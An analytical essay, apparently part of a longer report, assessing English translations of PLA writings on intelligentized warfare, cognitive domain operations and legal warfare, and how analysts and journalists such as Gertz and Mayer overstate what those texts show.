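The recommendation on core technology has become more pressing since 2020 because American export controls now restrict China's access to advanced chips. Civil-military integration matters especially for AI because companies and universities do much of the leading work. The recommendation on theory implies that the PLA had not yet worked out how to fight with these systems.

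None of the five recommendations is about safety. None is devoted to testing AI weapons before use, keeping a human in control of the decision to fire, or preventing two automated forces from escalating a crisis. This is a notable gap in a programme for senior officers, but, as with the older textbooks, an omission is weak evidence about what the PLA does.

Elsewhere, *Science of Military Strategy 2020* discusses at length the Party's control over its own people. Its new section on political work in wartime covers unifying soldiers' thinking, keeping Party organisations strong and managing the news. The section warns that psychological warfare and attempts to make soldiers defect have become "increasingly intense" in informatized and intelligentized wars. The danger it associates with intelligentized war is therefore that an enemy will influence Chinese troops. A promise of firm political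 control does not solve the separate problem that a machine might act against its commander's intentions.

A search of CASI's PDF for "artificial intelligence" or "intelligentized" may miss relevant passages, because the translation error can leave only the word "intelligence" in them.

### Is intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm"?

In the 2025 article *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Peyton Mayer, a doctoral student who works on security and military innovation, draws a large conclusion from the 2020 edition. Mayer argues that it marks a "decisive doctrinal turn" and makes intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict", then discusses what the change means for American and Japanese defence planning.

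*Science of Military Strategy 2020* supports part of this. Its postscript says the book was revised partly to reflect a "major trend in the form of warfare shifting from informationization to intelligentization" (p. 452). The book plainly predicts that AI will become more important, and chapters across it were changed accordingly. If Mayer had claimed only that the PLA now teaches its senior officers to expect intelligentized war, the postscript would be good evidence.

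The word "dominant" is harder to defend. The war-planning chapter, where one would expect a new paradigm to have the most effect, still concerns informatized local wars. Science of Military Strategy 2020 did change the "basic operational form", its standard term for the main way in which modern forces fight, from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations". The new form calls for close coordination on land, at sea and in the air, in space and cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum, and in people's perceptions and judgement. AI could help with that coordination, but the book does not make intelligentized operations the basic form.

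The section on the intelligent domain takes up only seven pages, about 1.5% of the book, though page count is a crude measure of emphasis. One of the section's recommendations is about balancing priorities. A Jamestown Foundation article that compares the 2020 text directly with its predecessor concludes that the book is "not a fundamental rethinking of China's military strategy".

Mayer's reading of the book is hard to check from his references. He gives no page numbers, and his reference list links to CASI's PDF but labels it "Author's translation", so it is unclear whether he worked from the Chinese or from the machine translation. For the claim that the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, he cites a 2022 work by Fravel that is missing from the list. The only Fravel entry is the article comparing the 2001 and 2013 editions, which is not evidence of what a different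 institution wrote in 2020.

Some of the article's most striking points also come from outside the textbook. Mayer suggests that Chinese forces could use DeepSeek's language models for propaganda and war games, but DeepSeek was founded in 2023, after the textbook came out. He cites a 2024 Chinese article for the idea that the PLA treats human-level AI as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma. These may be fair predictions about the PLA, but they are not evidence of what Xiao Tianliang's team taught officers in 2020.

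He is more cautious about results than about doctrine, and expects chip shortages, the PLA's rigid organisation and unsolved technical problems to prevent any quick advantage. He calls the book "a doctrinal bet". "Bet" seems about right for the postscript, but "doctrinal" is too strong for a teaching text.

### Studies that start from other Chinese sources

CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study from the same period as the textbook, gives a fuller idea of what Chinese writers thought AI would do in war. It surveys 52 articles published in Party, government and PLA media between October 2017 and December 2020. CNA is an American research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy.

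The Chinese writers in the survey expected AI to speed up every step from collecting information to acting on it. They thought autonomous machines would carry war into places where people struggle to operate, such as outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions. They also expected each side to attack the other's data, algorithms and computers to make enemy commanders misjudge the situation. The articles discuss this weakness of military AI as something to exploit in an enemy.

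These articles present intelligentized warfare as a future very different from the present. The textbook appeared near the end of the same period, and its planning chapter is considerably more conservative. An article writer can speculate about the war of 2040, but a textbook is meant to prepare colonels for a war that could begin during their next posting. Pollpeter and Kerrigan are therefore the better guide to the range of Chinese ideas in 2020, and the textbook is better evidence of which ideas had reached the classroom. Both predate the language models that have since transformed the field.

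Rice's practice of leaving *weishe* untranslated would also suit *zhinenghua*. An analyst could quote CASI's English for the general argument and give the Chinese term and page number wherever the argument depends on that term.

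## Shorter texts on air warfare, law and persuasion, and how they are used

Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed PLA ideas about AI by comparing 52 Chinese articles. A reader with only one newspaper article from the "In Their Own Words" series needs another way to judge how much of the PLA shares its author's view. Three recent translations, on air warfare, language and law, raise the same problem.

Outside the main textbooks, the series is very mixed. *Hypersonic Vehicle Technology* is a translated reference book for engineers, teachers and students, with eight chapters on the technology and eight on its development in various countries. The China Aerospace Studies Institute has also translated lectures from a course book on the military geography of the Taiwan Strait, which a Chinese invasion force would have to cross.

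### Chai Shan on future air warfare

"How Will the Form of Air Warfare Change in the Future?" is by Chai Shan, a military author who had already written about air power. It came out in September 2025 in the Central Military Commission's newspaper, the Liberation Army News, also known in English as the PLA Daily. CASI released its translation in early 2026, and the reporter Bill Gertz quoted it at length in The Washington Times (2026) on 12 February.

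Chai first expects air forces to rely more on uncrewed and autonomous aircraft, which will spread out and fight in swarms. Crewed aircraft will remain, with drone formations adding to their sensors and firepower.

In the next step, stealth aircraft with long-range and hypersonic missiles would disperse over a wide area and become "operational endpoints" in a network. Sensors elsewhere in the network, including in space, would help them find targets, so a pilot could fire at an enemy far out of sight.

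Chai's next target is the enemy's ability to understand the battle. "Hard kills" destroy the enemy's smart weapons, while "soft kills" use deepfakes, computer viruses and "algorithmic fog" to confuse the enemy. The aim is the "cognitive collapse" of the enemy's whole air warfare system, both software and commanders.

The end point is "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized aerial combat", in which AI shapes the fighting. Uncrewed aircraft would lead the force, adapting and coordinating among themselves, and AI systems would make decisions and manage them. AI is therefore the basis of one's own force and a weak point in the enemy's. The passages that Gertz quotes do not address the obvious problem that the enemy could also use deepfakes and viruses, and they leave open which decisions a human commander would keep.

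### Language in cognitive domain operations

*Language confrontation in cognitive domain operations* (2022) is a six-page translation of a piece by Liang Xiaobo of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. "Cognitive domain operations" is the PLA's term for attempts to shape how people think and decide. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations* describes their goal as "mind superiority" (*zhinaoquan*), which PLA theorists add to the older goals of superiority at sea, in the air and in information.

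A PLA academic would naturally connect this with language, because an army that wants to change minds abroad has to know what people there are already saying and write messages that do not sound foreign. Few officers can do either in Vietnamese, for example.

Software can do some of this work if it is trained on enough text. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024), in *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, report that the PLA has spent at least five years building collections of foreign-language texts to train machine translation tools. They found that PLA translation research serves influence operations, cooperation with the Russian military and efforts to follow American policy debates on social media. CASI also uses machine translation to read PLA texts.

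### A casebook on legal warfare

The Chinese original of *Legal Warfare*, titled *Legal Warfare: 100 Cases — Classic Case Analysis*, is 619 pages long, according to Gertz in The Washington Times of 6 May 2026. The PLA's official press published it in November 2004 with Cong Wensheng as chief editor, according to 林 (Lin), a Taiwanese army major who compared PLA definitions of legal warfare. The book was a training text, and CASI released the English translation on 4 May 2026.

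Legal warfare is one of the PLA's "three warfares", along with psychological warfare and the struggle for public opinion. According to the casebook, law cannot kill an enemy, but it can weaken an enemy's fighting power and make one's own force more effective. The casebook therefore judges legal warfare by its contribution to military victory, not by results in court. Legal warfare involves choosing laws that favour China and drawing attention to the enemy's legal obligations. It begins before the fighting and continues afterwards, when law helps to stabilise occupied territory.

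One case is China's 1958 shelling of Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island close to the mainland. During the 48-day operation, China declared a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and demanded that American ships get permission before entering it. By China's account, any US warship that came close to help the island was then breaking the law.

Cheng (2012), in *Winning Without Fighting*, cites three pages of the Chinese book for the claim that the United States used law to justify bombing a bunker and retreating Iraqi troops in the first Gulf War. He also cites it for Chinese analysts' conclusion that legal warfare needs military power behind it, because Iraq lost the 2003 war even though they thought it had the better legal case.

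Neither Gertz nor Cheng reports anything about AI from the book, unsurprisingly given its date. Cheng was using it 14 years before CASI's translation appeared, but he calls it *Discussion of 100 Examples and Solutions* and spells the editor's name "Zong Wenshen", so a reader who knows no Chinese could easily think his source and CASI's *Legal Warfare* are different books.

### How much weight a single text can bear

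A textbook has some authority because officers have to study it. A newspaper article's authority depends instead on the author's post, the outlet, and whether others in the PLA repeat the view.

Chai's post is weak evidence of how authoritative the article is, because "military author" could mean a staff officer who plans air operations or a journalist with no contact with such officers. The outlet is better evidence, since the Central Military Commission is unlikely to let its own newspaper contradict official policy on a subject like this. CASI described the article as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", which seems fair. But orthodoxy only means that the Commission finds the article acceptable, not that it has adopted the article's forecast.

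Other orthodox articles have a different emphasis. The Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute included excerpts from earlier translations when it announced Yu and Zhang (2024), *Strengthen National Defense Mobilization and Reserve Force Construction*. One excerpt is from an article by Zhang Long in People's Navy, the Chinese navy's newspaper, about what AI "can" and "cannot" do. Zhang Long warns against both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do everything. Chai and Zhang Long do not directly contradict each other, but someone who had read only Chai would think the PLA more certain about AI than it is.

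Many others share Chai's view of uncrewed weapons. Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin, also in People's Navy, write that intelligent uncrewed systems can find and attack targets without control from the rear, using authority that commanders give them in advance. Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" in his report to the 2022 Party congress. But People's Navy ran the series containing both naval articles partly to explain that report, so Zhao and Su's article is not independent support for the idea. When PLA authors repeat a phrase of Xi's, they confirm that the idea is official policy, but they may have no separate reason to think it will work.

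Repetition is also poor evidence of what the PLA can do. An analyst of PLA Daily articles judged in War on the Rocks that China's most ambitious cognitive operations, such as directly manipulating senior decision-makers, remain largely theoretical. China already uses simpler methods, and Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported a sharp increase in Chinese disinformation and bot activity in 2025.

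Liang is an academic in a school of basic military and political education. Zeng Huafeng, a leading theorist of the "cognitive space", works at the same university, so agreement between the two could reflect one institution's interests. The text collections are stronger support because Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith draw on research at another institution, the PLA's Information Engineering University, and because collecting text for five years takes more commitment than writing a second essay.

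*Legal Warfare* is the best supported of the three. 林 quotes definitions by four PLA legal specialists from 2004 and 2005, including Cong's, and all four treat law as a means of fighting. Kittrie (2024) writes in *Lawfare, China, and the Grey Zone* that the Party's Central Committee and the Central Military Commission approved the three warfares in 2003, and that PLA authors have since written several texts entirely about legal warfare.

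Kittrie also describes how China built artificial islands on two South China Sea reefs that are naturally under water at high tide, then ordered US Navy planes nearby to leave what it called its territory. An international tribunal had ruled in 2016 that the reefs carry no right to a territorial sea. China's actions are better evidence that it uses legal claims for military ends than anything in a casebook from 2004, though they do not show that officials followed the casebook.

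### What happens in the news

In his February article, Gertz called Chai's piece, a signed newspaper article, "an internal Chinese military report". The word "internal" makes it sound like a leaked plan, as it did with the course lectures that the paper covered in 2021.

The bigger problem is that Gertz presents Chai's forecasts as Chinese programmes. He writes that the PLA "is developing these types of air warfare capabilities", and lists "decision-centric warfare", "mosaic warfare" and "algorithmic warfare" among the new types of war. But mosaic warfare is an American idea, promoted by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA since about 2017. Chai was probably describing where air warfare is heading worldwide, with the United States as a leading example. He predicted only that such things "could appear on the battlefield" in the "not-too-distant future".

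China may well be building much of what Chai describes, but a reporter would need evidence such as test flights, contracts or exercises to show it. An American planner who took the February article at face value might believe the PLA already has a system that exists only in an essay, or prepare for it years too early. Gertz named the author, the newspaper and CASI, so a careful reader can trace the claim to its source.

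Gertz says his May article on legal warfare also drew on CASI's translation. Its main quotations fit Cheng's account of the Chinese casebook, especially that the goal is military victory. But the article makes old material seem current. Gertz opens with "China plans to support lethal military action" and gives the year 2004 only in the ninth paragraph. He then writes that legal warfare is "now" part of the PLA's political work regulations, which Cheng dates to December 2003, almost a year before the casebook came out.

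Gertz's only example from the book is Kinmen. Without the American cases, readers see a Chinese scheme for abusing the law and miss that its authors thought they were learning from the United States. An officer who believes that the other side already fights this way may see legal warfare as catching up.

Some translations reach people who may never see CASI's website. In its first update of 2026, CASI wrote that one translation had "formed the basis" for the weekly newsletter of the National Guard Association of the United States, which lobbies for America's part-time state forces. The update did not name the translation, but CASI released two that quarter, and Chai's article seems a likelier choice for a weekly newsletter than the missile textbook. Guard members reading about it would need to know that the article is one author's forecast.

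### What a director's note adds

The China Maritime Studies Institute gives its readers more of this help. Its director, the retired navy captain Christopher Sharman, sent out translations in 2024 with a note on who the authors were and why the text mattered. He introduced Yu and Zhang as staff of the College of Joint Operations at the PLA National Defense University, and noted that the 2022 Party congress report had called for stronger mobilisation and reserve forces, which is their subject. This shows a reader who knows no Chinese that the two are elaborating on existing policy rather than proposing something new. Sharman also pointed readers to his institute's own study of the navy's reserve.

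His note on a paper about torpedo attacks by uncrewed submarines is carefully worded. He writes that all five authors worked at the Chinese navy's Submarine Academy, "suggesting they may be familiar with the latest PLA research". Readers can check the affiliation and decide how much weight to give the inference. Even the shortest notes are useful. For the two People's Navy articles on AI and uncrewed forces, a single sentence explains that the newspaper published the series to teach naval personnel about intelligent warfare.

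The maritime institute also puts romanised Chinese after some difficult terms. Its translation of Yu and Zhang puts *zhinenghua* after "intelligent", which avoids the confusion that CASI's "military intelligence" causes.

CASI sometimes adds a little context, such as its remark about orthodoxy. For the hypersonics book, it printed the Chinese introduction, which describes the contents and intended readers. The introduction is useful but not independent, and an outside specialist might have added whether PLA engineers use the book.

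Notes can also mislead, because a director picks out what will interest his readers. Sharman's summary of the submarine paper mentions swarms and ambushes near chokepoints. The paper concludes more cautiously that machine learning is still struggling to reach practical use in logical reasoning, and it recommends combining it with combat simulation and older optimisation methods. Someone who read only the note would probably think the Chinese navy was closer to an autonomous torpedo attack than its own researchers thought.
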